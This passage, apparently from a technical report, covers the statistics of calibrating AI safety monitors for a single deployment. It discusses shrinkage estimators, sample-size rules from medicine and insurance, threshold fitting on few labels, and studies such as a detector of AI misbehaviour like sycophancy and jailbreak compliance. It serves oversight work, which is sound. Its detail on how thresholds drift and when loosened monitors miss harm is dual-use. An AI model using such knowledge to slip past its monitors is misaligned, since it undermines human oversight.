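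Clustering could overturn the finding that the default doesn't suit the help desk. If the 400 harmless conversations came from 40 users with ρ = 0.2, they would provide about as much information as 143 independent conversations. The interval for the false-positive rate would widen to roughly 0.9–7%, which includes the 1% target. Harmful cases may be even more clustered, because one persistent attacker can produce many of them. If all five harmful conversations were one person's attempts at the same request, they might provide little more information than a single case, for which the bound on the miss rate is 95%.

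### Label errors

When harm is rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can produce false labels that outnumber the real cases. Suppose reviewers label 118,000 conversations, find all 59 harmful ones, and wrongly mark one in a thousand harmless conversations as harmful. Their labels would then include about 118 false cases alongside the 59 real ones. A monitor that caught every real case and flagged none of the false ones would appear to miss two-thirds of the harm. The provider can correct most of these errors with little extra work by having a second person check the 177 conversations marked as harmful.

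Reviewers can also make the opposite error of labeling a harmful conversation harmless, which is harder to find because nobody rereads the conversations they passed. If reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle requests as the monitor, the measured miss rate will be too low. Under the order-statistic rule, one high-scoring harmful conversation among the help desk's 400 supposedly harmless ones could also set the new threshold by itself, and the monitor would then let similar conversations through.

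*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that when the sample contains such errors, the original rule holds the false-positive rate further below its limit than necessary. The paper derives a corrected rule that picks the same threshold or a lower one, which can reduce misses.

### Rules from medicine and insurance

Medical researchers face a similar question when they test a risk model on patients from a new hospital or region. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large data set to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. They recommended at least 100 events, meaning patients who had the outcome the model predicts, and ideally 200 or more.

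Later work found that the number of local examples needed depends on the model, the patients and what the researchers want to measure. In *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021), Snell, Archer and colleagues ran simulations for a model that diagnoses blood clots in deep veins.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic: how often a patient with a clot gets a higher score than one without | 0.1 | 85 |
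| Ratio of observed to expected clots, on a log scale | 0.2 | 302 |
| Calibration slope: whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough | 0.2 | 531 |

A hundred events would therefore be enough to check how well this model ranks patients, but far too few to check its probabilities.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size needed for each performance measure and using the largest. For a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, the calibration slope required the largest sample, 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. Narrowing the target width of the slope's confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.2 would have raised the requirement to 2,137 patients. A provider that uses a monitor's scores only to decide which cases to flag doesn't need a precise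 calibration slope, so it has no reason to copy these totals.

Whittle and colleagues extended the covid-19 example to performance at a fixed threshold. At a risk threshold of 10%, estimating the share of deteriorating patients that the model flags takes 42 patients, while estimating the share of unflagged patients who stay well takes 933. The first number is small because the model flags nearly 99% of the patients who deteriorate and because 43% of all the patients deteriorate, a base rate that few deployments come close to.

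Insurers have an older rule for deciding when a group of customers has enough claims of its own to set its premium without help from wider data. The usual standard for this "full credibility" is 1,082 claims. It comes from treating the number of claims as a Poisson variable, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean N. Actuaries want the observed number to fall within 5% of its mean with 90% probability. A normal variable stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, so

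0.05N = 1.645√N, and N = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082.

The 5% and the 90% are conventions. Accepting an error of 10% lowers the standard to 271 claims, and requiring a 95% probability raises it to 1,537. Actuaries give partial weight to a group's own claims when the group has fewer than the standard requires.

The actuarial standard applies to estimates of how often something happens, so for a monitor it best fits estimating a base rate or an alarm rate. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, a deployment would need more than two million conversations to reach 1,082 harmful cases, enough to estimate the base rate to within about 5%. But a few dozen or a few hundred harmful cases could be enough to show that a looser threshold adds little to the miss rate.

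*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) treats London as a new region for the covid-19 model and uses results from eight other British regions to estimate how the model might perform there. The gap between observed and predicted risk had a 95% interval of −12 to 9 percentage points for the average region. The interval for a single new region was wider, at −25 to 24 points, because regions differ. A provider planning a local check should likewise allow for a wider range of results than the uncertainty in its pooled average suggests.

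Sadatsafavi and colleagues then simulate studies of different sizes and calculate how much each would improve the choice between using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. This approach needed considerably fewer patients than precise calibration, since a rough estimate is often enough to identify the best option. They also describe a rule that multiplies the expected improvement by the number of future decisions it will affect and subtracts the cost of collecting the data. Under this rule, a help desk with little traffic could rarely justify labelling 118,000 conversations, even if it had that many.

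## Combining local and global evidence by shrinkage

The provider may never be able to label 118,000 help-desk conversations, but it already has data from 200 other deployments. Those data are less relevant than the help desk's own but far more plentiful, so the provider has to decide how much weight to give each source.

Local rates measured on small samples can be misleading. Suppose all 200 deployments had a true false-positive rate of exactly 1%, and the provider reviewed 100 harmless conversations from each. By chance alone, about 16 deployments would show a rate of 3% or more. If the provider reviewed 400 conversations from each, probably none would. Three flags in 100 conversations are therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference than 12 in 400, although both rates are 3%.

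Government statisticians face the same choice when a national survey reaches only a few people in each county. In the 1970s, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau needed income estimates for places with fewer than 1,000 people. They combined each place's sample with a prediction based on other information. That information included housing data and tax records, according to *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation* (2025). The combined estimates had a smaller average error than either the samples alone or the county averages.

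### The Fay-Herriot model

The model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979 has two equations, which Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, set out in their general form. The sampling equation describes how the local estimate z relates to the true value θ in deployment i:

z_i = θ_i + e_i, where e_i ~ N(0, V_i).

Here θ_i could be the deployment's true false-positive rate and z_i the rate measured on its labelled conversations. The error e_i is normally distributed with mean zero and sampling variance V_i.

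The linking equation describes how the true values relate to one another:

θ_i = x_i′β + v_i, where v_i ~ N(0, τ²).

The term x_i′β is a regression prediction based on known facts about the deployment, such as its industry. If the provider has no such facts, the prediction is the average across all deployments. The term v_i is the part of the true value that the prediction misses, and its variance τ² is the between-deployment variance. Drawing every v_i from the same distribution assumes that the deployments are exchangeable, meaning that nothing else known in advance distinguishes them.

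To combine the two sources, write μ for the predicted value and consider the estimate

w × z + (1 − w) × μ.

Its error is w × e − (1 − w) × v. If the sampling error is independent of the real differences between deployments, the expected squared error is

w²V + (1 − w)²τ².

The first part comes from noise in the local sample and the second from real differences that the prediction ignores. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wV = (1 − w)τ², and therefore

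w = τ²/(τ² + V).

With this local weight, w, the expected squared error is wV, which is lower than both V, the error of the local estimate alone, and τ², the error of the prediction alone.

The derivation doesn't require normal distributions. If both distributions are normal, the formula also gives the Bayesian posterior mean, with the linking equation as the prior. Estimating that prior from the deployments themselves makes the method empirical Bayes.

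### James-Stein estimation and credibility

Fay and Herriot presented their method as an extension of a 1961 result by Willard James and Charles Stein, who proved that shrinking several noisy estimates together can be more accurate overall than leaving each one alone. In one version of the result, J estimates have the same known variance V, and S is the sum of their squared distances from their mean. If J is at least four, moving every estimate towards the mean by the fraction (J − 3)V/S lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are.

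Bradley Efron and Carl Morris later gave an empirical Bayes explanation, in which the fraction is an estimate of V/(τ² + V), which equals 1 − w. *Generalized Maximum Likelihood Method in Linear Mixed Models* (Lahiri and Li, 2009) lists several early applications, including Efron and Morris's estimates of baseball players' batting averages and a 1974 study of false fire alarms in New York City. The guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinkage can make some individual estimates worse.

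Actuaries derived the same weight differently. In 1967, Hans Bühlmann proposed giving a group's own claims record the weight n/(n + K), where n is the number of observations. K is the variance of a single observation within a group, s², divided by the variance between groups, τ². Since the sampling variance of the group's average is V = s²/n, this weight equals τ²/(τ² + V).

Unlike the full-credibility standard of 1,082 claims, Bühlmann's formula never gives a group's own record all the weight. It also accounts for how much the groups differ. If they are nearly alike, the estimate for even a fairly large group should be based mostly on the pooled data.

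### The help desk's false-positive rate

Rates near zero don't fit the normal distribution well, because they can't go below zero. Statisticians therefore often apply the Fay-Herriot model to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as in recent work on prevalence rates in African countries that Rao and Rao describe. On this scale, the sampling variance of a rate p measured on n conversations is approximately

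V = 1/(n × p × (1 − p)).

For a low rate, this is roughly one divided by the number of flags.

Suppose that the centre of the pool is 1% and that τ is 0.5 on the log-odds scale. About 95% of deployments then have true false-positive rates between 0.4% and 2.6%. For the help desk's 12 flags in 400 conversations, V is about 0.086, so w = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.086), or about 0.74. The log-odds are −3.476 for the local rate of 3% and −4.595 for the pool's 1%. The combined estimate is

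0.744 × (−3.476) + 0.256 × (−4.595) = −3.762,

which converts back to a rate of about 2.3%.

| | 12 flags in 400 | 3 flags in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Local rate | 3% | 3% |
| Sampling variance V | 0.086 | 0.344 |
| Local weight w | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Combined estimate | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 95% interval | 1.4–3.7% | 0.8–3.3% |

With 400 conversations, the help desk's estimated rate is still more than twice the 1% target, and the whole interval lies above the target. With 100 conversations, the provider couldn't rule out that the default meets the target. Bühlmann's K is about 137 here, so the local and pooled rates would get equal weight if the provider had reviewed 137 conversations.

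These figures treat the conversations as independent. If the 400 conversations came from 40 users, with the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, V would be 2.8 times as large. The local weight would fall to 0.51 and the estimate to 1.8%, so a provider that ignores clustering shrinks too little.

As the help desk's traffic grows, the local weight for its false-positive rate will approach one, because the provider can estimate that rate closely from the number of alarms alone. Shrinkage matters for longer for the miss rate, because harmful cases accumulate slowly.

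### A better target than the pool's average

The average of the provider's other healthcare deployments may predict a veterinary help desk's false-positive rate better than the average of all 200 deployments. Suppose that the healthcare deployments centre on a rate of 2%, and that τ among them is only 0.3 because they resemble one another. Shrinking towards 2% gives the help desk an estimate of 2.5% instead of 2.3%. If the provider had found 3 flags in 100 conversations, the same change of target would raise the estimate from 1.6% to 2.2%. The change is larger in the second case because the smaller sample gives the local rate less weight.

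The model's covariates, the known facts in x, could include industry, language and type of user. The provider could also nest its deployments in categories, so that the estimate for a veterinary help desk draws first on other healthcare deployments and then on the whole pool. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) proposes a model of this kind for measuring how well an AI system performs in each of many domains. One of its examples nests 34 task types in five benchmarks. In tests on a benchmark and on real agent traffic, the paper's methods gave more accurate estimates than each domain's own data alone, and their 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

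*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* applies a similar idea to a safety detector's scores. To recalibrate the detector with a few labelled examples, it rescales the scores separately in each cluster of similar inputs. It also fits a global rescaling, but uses it only as a target towards which to shrink each cluster's rescaling.

A poor regression prediction does the most damage where local data are scarce, because estimates for poorly measured units depend on it most. However, the usual way of fitting the regression gives the most influence to well-measured units. Rao and Rao describe an alternative that gives more weight to the noisier units. This method can be considerably more accurate than the usual one when the regression has the wrong form, and is about as accurate when the form is right and there are many units.

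No choice of target can correct a biased local sample. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated a language model's responses. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias didn't decrease as they added labels, and their 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time. Shrinkage can make such a bias harder to notice. A large sample of customer complaints would have a small V, so the formula would give it a weight close to one.

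### Deployments with no alarms

The log-odds method fails when a deployment has no alarms, because log(0) is undefined and the formula for V divides by zero. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) describes a similar problem in a map of 300 areas. For 12 of them, the usual variance estimate could not be computed or was at or near zero. The paper's solution was to add one imaginary cluster of respondents to each of those 12 areas, giving the cluster the same prevalence as the larger region around it.

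The beta-binomial model builds imaginary data into the method from the start. Its prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, and works as if the provider had already reviewed a + b harmless conversations and found a of them flagged. After x flags in n real conversations, the estimate is

(a + x)/(a + b + n).

This is again a weighted average of the local rate and the prior mean a/(a + b), where the local rate has weight n/(n + K) and K = a + b. A prior with a = 4 and b = 396 has a mean of 1% and about the same spread as in the earlier example.

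| Flags | Local rate | Beta-binomial estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 0 in 400 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 3 in 100 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 12 in 400 | 3% | 2.0% |

The last two estimates are lower than the 1.6% and 2.3% from the log-odds method, largely because the two priors differ in shape. Under the beta prior, only about 0.2% of deployments have true rates above 3%, compared with 1.3% under the log-odds prior. The provider can check which prior fits better if it has many deployments with plenty of data.

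The same formula applies to the miss rate. Suppose the pool's miss rate is 20% and miss rates vary across deployments according to a beta distribution with a = 4 and b = 16. The help desk had no misses in five harmful conversations, but this local record gets a weight of only 0.2, so the help desk's estimated miss rate falls only to 4/25, or 16%.

Even when a deployment has some alarms, its estimated V can be unreliable. With τ = 0.5, a deployment with 1 flag in 100 gets a local weight of 0.20, while one with 6 in 100 gets 0.59. If both have the same true rate, the one with more flags by chance keeps more of its error. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (2026) names the lack of reliable variance estimates as an obstacle to using the Fay-Herriot model more routinely. Statisticians usually smooth the variances, for example by using the relationship between variance and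 rate across all units to predict each one.

### Estimating how much deployments differ

The examples so far simply assumed a value for τ, but the provider has to estimate it. Local estimates vary partly because the deployments really differ and partly because of sampling noise. The simplest method subtracts the second source from the total:

estimated τ² = variance of the local estimates − average V.

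If the log-odds of the measured rates have a variance of 0.55 across deployments and the average V is 0.30, the estimate of τ² is 0.25. N. G. N. Prasad and J. N. K. Rao's estimator of 1990 extends this subtraction to models with covariates. Fay and Herriot's original method gives noisy units less influence, by choosing the τ² that solves

Σ (z_i − predicted value)²/(τ² + V_i) = J − p,

where J is the number of units and p is the number of regression coefficients.

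The subtraction can give a negative variance, which is impossible. If the local estimates happen to have a variance of only 0.28, the result is −0.02, and statisticians normally set τ² to zero. Every deployment's local weight is then also zero, so a deployment with 100,000 reviewed conversations gets the same estimate as a new one with the same covariates.

The estimate of τ² can be zero even when the deployments differ. If the true τ² is 0.25 and V is 0.30 everywhere, a provider with ten deployments would get zero about one time in six, and a provider with 200 would almost never get it. But if the true τ² were only 0.01, with the same V, even a provider with 200 deployments would get zero nearly 40% of the time.

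In a model of child poverty for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, all four standard methods that Lahiri and Li tried estimated the between-state variance for 1992 at zero. The combined estimates therefore gave no weight to the survey's direct results, even in states where the survey was precise. A common formula for prediction intervals also gave every state an interval of zero width.

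Prasad and Rao's correction addresses the false precision. The basic error formula, wV, treats τ² and the regression coefficients as known. Their corrected estimate of the mean squared error is

wV + g₂ + 2g₃,

where g₂ is the error from estimating the regression and g₃ is the error from estimating τ². The last term counts twice because putting an estimated τ² into wV makes that term too small by about g₃ on average. If the estimate of τ² is zero, the corrected error stays above zero, but the local weight is still zero.

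The extra terms matter most when there are few deployments. For the help desk's 400 conversations, the expected squared error with a known τ² is 0.064, compared with 0.086 for the local rate alone. If the provider estimates τ² from 200 other deployments, each with a V of 0.30, the error rises by about 1%. With ten such deployments, it rises to about 0.081, so shrinkage is only slightly better than using the local rate alone.

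Maximum likelihood estimates τ² as the value that makes the observed data most probable, which is sometimes zero. Adjusted likelihood prevents a zero estimate by multiplying the likelihood by τ² before maximizing it. The product is zero at τ² = 0, so its maximum must be at a positive value of τ². In the 1993 poverty data, ordinary maximum likelihood gave an estimate of 0.43, and the adjusted method gave 2.42.

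That example also shows that the method tends to overestimate τ². *Comparison of some positive variance estimators for the Fay-Herriot small area model* studies a compromise that replaces a standard estimate with the adjusted one only when the standard estimate is zero.

Whether overestimating τ is safer than underestimating it depends on how much local data there is. If the true τ is 0.5 and the provider uses 1, the expected squared error rises by about 16% for the deployment with 400 conversations and 43% for the one with 100. If the provider uses 0.25, the increases are 55% and 29%. Small mistakes have little effect; for the help desk, an estimate of τ² that is 20% too low raises the expected squared error by about 1%.

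### Empirical and full hierarchical Bayes

Empirical Bayes picks one value of τ² and then usually treats it as the true value. Full hierarchical Bayes instead puts a prior distribution on τ² and averages the results over all plausible values. With a suitable prior, values above zero keep some probability, so the results don't depend on τ² = 0 alone.

Suppose the data leave three values of τ plausible for the help desk's pool, with probabilities of 25% for 0.25, 50% for 0.5 and 25% for 1. These values give estimates of 1.6%, 2.3% and 2.8%. Averaging them on the log-odds scale gives about 2.2%, close to the earlier answer. But the 95% interval widens from 1.4–3.7% to roughly 1.2–4%, because it now includes the uncertainty about τ.

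According to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), full hierarchical models generally give better-calibrated intervals than empirical Bayes methods that plug in a single estimate. The full models take more computing and require the provider to choose a prior for τ². This choice should make little difference with 200 deployments but could noticeably affect the result with ten. A provider with few deployments has the most to gain from the full method, but should also check whether its conclusion holds under a different prior.

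### A test on 1,394 raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested shrinkage on scores from reward models, the AI models that developers use in training to predict how people would rate a language model's responses. People use rating scales differently. For example, some rate everything high, and others use only a narrow range. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings together may therefore not predict any particular person's ratings well.

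PEBS leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a small correction for each rater. It fits a line that converts the model's score into that rater's rating. The line's offset captures how high the rater scores in general, and its slope captures how strongly their ratings respond to the model's score. PEBS then shrinks each offset and slope towards the population's values, using w = τ²/(τ² + V). It estimates τ² with the subtraction method and sets negative results to zero.

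Raj evaluated the method on 1,394 PRISM raters who had each given at least six ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. The error measure is the root mean squared error on ratings not used for fitting.

| Method | Error | Change from the pooled line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One pooled line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

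Most of the gain came from treating the raters individually, and shrinkage added about 1.5 percentage points. But these averages include many raters with plenty of ratings. When Raj varied the number of ratings per person, separate lines did not match the pooled line until 20 ratings, while shrinkage did better than the pooled line from five ratings onwards.

With about three ratings per person, shrinkage did worse than the pooled line. With the correct weights, that shouldn't happen on average, since wV is always below τ². Shrinkage probably did worse because weights estimated from so few ratings are unreliable. Raj recommends using the pooled line until a rater has given at least five ratings. That number is specific to these ratings, so a provider shouldn't adopt it as a minimum number of harmful cases.

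Compared with the pooled line, shrinkage reduced the error for 71.9% of the raters and increased it for 28.1%. Chance probably explains some of the increases, but shrinkage also pulls raters with truly unusual habits towards the average. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the standard model shrinks a truly unusual unit by the same fraction as any other unit with the same sampling variance.

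In stricter tests, the gain fell to 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, and to 5.88% when the test ratings came from conversations the method had not seen. Shrinking only the offsets gave a gain of 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes gave 0.74%, so the raters' general levels mattered much more than their sensitivity to the score.

Raj also checked whether demographic facts could replace the individual corrections. Of six characteristics, including age, region and education, only gender had a statistically clear relationship with the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. A provider therefore can't assume that an obvious covariate such as industry will predict much, and should check how much it reduces τ².

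In a test closer to safety monitoring, Raj applied the method to 100 people's ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were. The error fell by 9.66% compared with the pooled line. But shrinkage failed in another test, which treated five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. With two of the reward models trained to score coherence, the error on coherence more than doubled. Those two models gave nearly the same score to every response, which may explain the failure, though Raj doesn't claim to have shown the cause.

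PEBS calibrates reward scores, and its error measure treats a rating ten points too high the same as one ten points too low, anywhere on the scale. But for a monitor with a fixed threshold, only errors that move a case across the threshold change what happens, and missing a harmful case may do far more damage than a false alarm. The calibration also left the order of each rater's predicted ratings unchanged, so the model still picked the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs. Similarly, an upward-sloping line fitted for one deployment can change how many cases a monitor flags there, but it can't improve how well the monitor ranks harmful cases above harmless ones.

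## Choosing which part of the calibration to make local

Shrinkage determines how far to move a local estimate, but the provider also has to decide what to adjust. It could give the help desk its own threshold, its own conversion of scores into probabilities, or its own retrained monitor. The larger changes can repair more kinds of misfit but need more local data.

### Five changes, from least to most data

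| Change | Numbers to fit | What it can repair | Local data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | 1 | Too many or too few alarms | Harmless cases to check false alarms, harmful ones to check misses |
| Shift all scores by a constant | 1 | Probabilities that are too high or too low throughout | The base rate, or labelled cases of both kinds |
| Change shift and slope | 2 | Probabilities that are also too extreme or too cautious | Labelled cases of both kinds across the range of scores |
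| Fit a new curve | Several or many | Probabilities that are wrong in only part of the range | Many labelled cases in each part of the range |
| Retrain the monitor | Up to all its parameters | Harmful cases that rank below harmless ones | Far more labelled cases of both kinds |

Engineers usually apply the shift and the slope to the log-odds, so that the results stay between 0 and 1. If p is the monitor's score, the new score p′ satisfies

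log-odds(p′) = a + b × log-odds(p),

where a is the shift and b is the slope. A shift alone keeps b at 1. With no shift and a slope of one half, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25, which suits a monitor whose scores are too extreme.

If only the base rate differs from the pool's, the right shift is the deployment's base rate minus the pool's, both in log-odds. Suppose 1% of the pool's cases are harmful but only 0.1% of a deployment's are. Then a is about −2.3, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.09. The correction loosens the monitor considerably if the provider leaves the threshold at 0.5, because the monitor then flags only cases whose original score was at least 0.91.

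Flagging depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift, a slope or a new upward-sloping curve can't improve it more than a different threshold could. These changes are useful when someone relies on the probabilities themselves. For example, if reviewers work through a single queue of alarms from all 200 deployments, sorted by probability, a local curve would change where the help desk's alarms come in the queue.

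In *Beyond Agreement*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these changes on a task outside safety monitoring. They had eight language models find gene, disease and chemical names in biomedical texts, and scored each candidate name by how many models proposed it. They looked for a threshold at which 95% of the selected candidates would be correct. The threshold on the raw count selected 293 candidates, each proposed by all eight models. Thresholds set after Platt scaling, which fits a shift and a slope, and after isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls, selected the same 293.

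A scorer trained on labelled candidates from 60% of the documents did much better. It also used features such as a name's length and frequency. It selected 1,340 candidates, 94% of them correct, and found 59% of all the correct candidates, up from 13%. The improvement came from new information, which recalibrating the old score could not supply.

### What many small samples can teach

A provider with many deployments could fit one calibration curve to all their labels, a separate curve for each deployment, or a common curve with local corrections. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026) works out how accurate any such method can be. It studies models that return a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer writes. The relationship between the model's stated probability and the true one differs for each question, and there are only a few labels per question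 to estimate it from. For a safety monitor, each deployment corresponds to a question.

Which part of the calibration to make local depends on what the questions have in common. Pooling all the labels can reveal a common curve, but only a question's own labels can show how that question departs from it. When a question has few labels and its departure is small, ignoring the departure causes less error than estimating it.

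To state this exactly, let there be m questions with n labels each. The true curve for question j is

g_j(p) = the probability that the answer is yes when the model's score is p,

and Li and Yang assume that it never falls as p rises. They compare each g_j with a common curve g₀ and limit the difference in two ways. It is never larger than τ at any score, and its total movement up and down across the range of scores is at most V. If V is zero, each question's curve is the common one moved up or down by a constant, which they call its offset.

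The error of a method is the squared difference between its fitted curves and the true ones, averaged over scores and questions. In the worst case, and up to constant factors, the smallest error that any method can achieve is

(mn)^(−2/3) + min(τ², 1/n) + min(τ², V², (V/n)^(2/3)).

The first term is the error in the common curve, which shrinks as the total number of labels grows. The second is the error in each question's offset. Ignoring an offset of size τ gives a squared error of τ², while estimating it from n labels gives an error of order 1/n, so using the better method gives the smaller of the two. The third term is the error from any remaining difference in shape.

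Here τ is a maximum distance, whereas under shrinkage it was a standard deviation, so some deployments could lie further than τ from the average. One unusual question is now enough to make τ large. The second term still reflects a trade-off similar to the one in shrinkage, but it chooses between the local and common values instead of blending them.

Li and Yang work through a case with 300 questions and 16 labels each, ignoring constant factors:

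| What the labels have to determine | Labels used | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A separate curve for one question | 16 | 16^(−2/3) ≈ 0.16 |
| The common curve | 4,800 | 4,800^(−2/3) ≈ 0.0035 |
| One question's offset | 16 | at most 1/16 ≈ 0.06 |

If the questions differ only by offsets, the common curve with local offsets has a total error of about 0.07, less than half that of separate curves. Most of that error comes from the offsets, so adding more questions would hardly help.

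The two parts of the second term are equal when τ = 1/√n. With 16 labels, estimating an offset is therefore worthwhile only if curves can differ from the common one by more than about 25 percentage points. This threshold falls to about 10 points with 100 labels and 5 with 400. These thresholds are rough because of the missing constants.

Differences in shape reduce the benefit of pooling. If V is 1 and τ is at least 0.4, the third term alone is about 0.16 with 16 labels, so in order of magnitude the common curve offers no advantage over separate ones. A correction with a shift and a slope falls in between. The theorem covers it but doesn't use the fact that it has only two numbers to fit, so the true error may be lower than the formula gives.

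A squared error of 0.06 corresponds to a typical error of about 25 percentage points. An error that size may be tolerable for questions whose answer is often yes, but it is far too large for estimating a probability of harm near 0.1%.

### Tuning once for all deployments

A provider that uses local corrections still has to decide how large they may be. It could let each deployment's own labels decide, or make one choice for all of them. Li and Yang's method makes one choice, in four steps:

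1. Split each question's labels into two halves.
2. Using the first halves, fit a common curve and then a correction for each question, with a limit on the size of the corrections.
3. Repeat this for a range of limits.
4. Add up the errors on the second halves across all questions, and keep the limit with the lowest total.

Each question still gets its own correction, but all the questions together determine how much correction to allow.

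Li and Yang compared the two approaches in simulations with 10 to 300 questions and 8 to 256 labels each. The four fixed methods ranged from one pooled curve to a separate curve for every question. When they chose a method for each question using only that question's labels, the error was typically about 2.5 times that of the best fixed method, and 14.6 times in the worst setting. When they chose one method for all questions, using the errors summed across them, the error was typically 1.05 times that of the best fixed method, and never more than 1.40 times. Eight or sixteen labels are too few to choose reliably between methods, and more questions don't help if the choice is made separately for each one.

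They added the shared rule to the simulations after seeing the separate choices fail, so its results are less conclusive than if they had fixed the rule in advance. They also prove that methods using only a question's own labels must do worse than a shared choice as the numbers of questions and labels grow. But the proof doesn't specify how large those numbers must be, and it doesn't cover most of the simulated methods, which had access to the pooled curve.

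The results also have two limits that matter for safety. First, they concern the average error over questions. A method can achieve the best possible average and still do badly on one question, which could be the deployment with the most dangerous traffic. Second, the theory assumes that every question has the same distribution of scores. This is probably false for the help desk, since its harmless conversations seem to score higher than the pool's. Li and Yang list a guarantee for the worst question and an extension to differing score distributions as open problems.

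### Thresholds fitted on ten labels

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, is one of the models that motivated this theory. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested it as a detector of AI misbehaviour, such as flattering users or complying with jailbreaks. On 31 benchmarks, they described the misbehaviour in a general yes-or-no question and used Jev's probability of "yes" as the score.

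Jev was well calibrated on the pooled data, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.047, but poorly calibrated within individual benchmarks. The median ECE there was 0.168, while a perfectly calibrated model would have shown about 0.074 on samples of that size. Jev's ranking was better, with a median AUROC (the chance that a case of misbehaviour scores higher than a harmless case) of 0.886.

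Guo and colleagues then fitted a threshold for each benchmark to maximise F1.

| How they set the threshold | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 0.706 |
| Fitted on 10 labels | 0.793 |
| Fitted on 20 labels | 0.797 |
| Fitted on 50 labels (26 benchmarks) | 0.803 |
| Cross-validated: fitted on one half of the data, tested on the other | 0.822 |
| Best threshold in hindsight | 0.849 |

Ten labels gave three quarters of the gain from cross-validation and about 60% of the largest possible gain. They also did better than a correction that used no labels, which estimates the base rate from the scores and shifts the probabilities to match. That correction lowered Jev's median F1 to 0.571 or 0.690, depending on its starting point.

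Fitting a threshold on ten labels had uneven effects across benchmarks. It raised the median F1 from 0.535 to 0.829 on four benchmarks whose labels came from a simple rule that nobody had checked against people's judgments. On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, it typically lowered F1 by 0.025. Part of the overall improvement may therefore reflect a better match to unchecked labels.

Using more labels didn't reliably prevent losses. The cross-validated threshold failed on 10 of the 31 benchmarks. On four, which had only 7 to 27 harmless cases each, it did no better than flagging every case. On the other six, it did worse than the default by 0.013 to 0.156. Those six each had at least 18 cases of misbehaviour and 36 harmless cases, so a shortage of either kind doesn't readily explain the losses.

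These results only partly apply to a provider. In the median benchmark, about 40% of cases were misbehaviour, so a sample of ten contained about four such cases. In a deployment where one case in a thousand is harmful, ten random labels would contain no harmful case 99% of the time. The best threshold for Jev was usually below 0.5 (median 0.35), so fitting it mostly tightened the detector, and the study provides little evidence about loosening one.

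Guo and colleagues also found a disagreement with human judgments that changing the threshold could not fix. On 491 responses written by GPT-3.5, Jev ranked harmful responses about as well as an existing automatic scorer, but its yes-or-no decisions agreed less well with people's. Its Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.668, compared with 0.790 for the scorer. The best threshold, chosen in hindsight, raised Jev's κ only to 0.688. Asking a more specific question raised it to 0.752, although the researchers had picked that question using the same human labels.

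The information Jev received could matter even more. In a privacy benchmark, giving it the list of items that counted as secret raised its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. The list also defined the benchmark's labels, which made the task easier. Even so, a provider should consider adding a customer's policy to the monitor's input before retraining the monitor, since adding the policy may need much less data.

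### A threshold that failed on new videos

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, provide a more extreme case. Their detector is a simple classifier that estimates, from the internal activations of a video question-answering model, whether the model has already seen the part of the video that contains the answer. They trained it on one collection and applied it unchanged to clips from 42 videos in another.

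The ranking transferred fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.832 for a detector trained on the new collection. But at the old threshold, the detector classified the evidence as having arrived in 99.3% of the clips, and its accuracy was 13.8%. Refitting the threshold on eight of the new videos raised accuracy to 86.5%, close to the 86.8% from a threshold chosen on the new collection.

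Eight videos could still supply several hundred labelled clips, since the collection has about 93 clips per video, but clips from the same video are not independent.

The improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Since the detector returned yes for nearly every clip and was right 13.8% of the time, the evidence had arrived in about 14% of the clips. A detector that always returned no would therefore be about 86% accurate. Ben-Ami and colleagues report that the best possible threshold beats a constant answer by at most 2.8 percentage points. The refitted threshold stopped the detector from returning yes almost everywhere, but the detector's accuracy doesn't show that it could pick out the clips where the evidence had arrived.

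### Why better F1 or accuracy can mean more misses

Both measures combine misses and false alarms into one number, so a large reduction in false alarms can hide an increase in misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are harmful and the provider loosens the threshold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases caught | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
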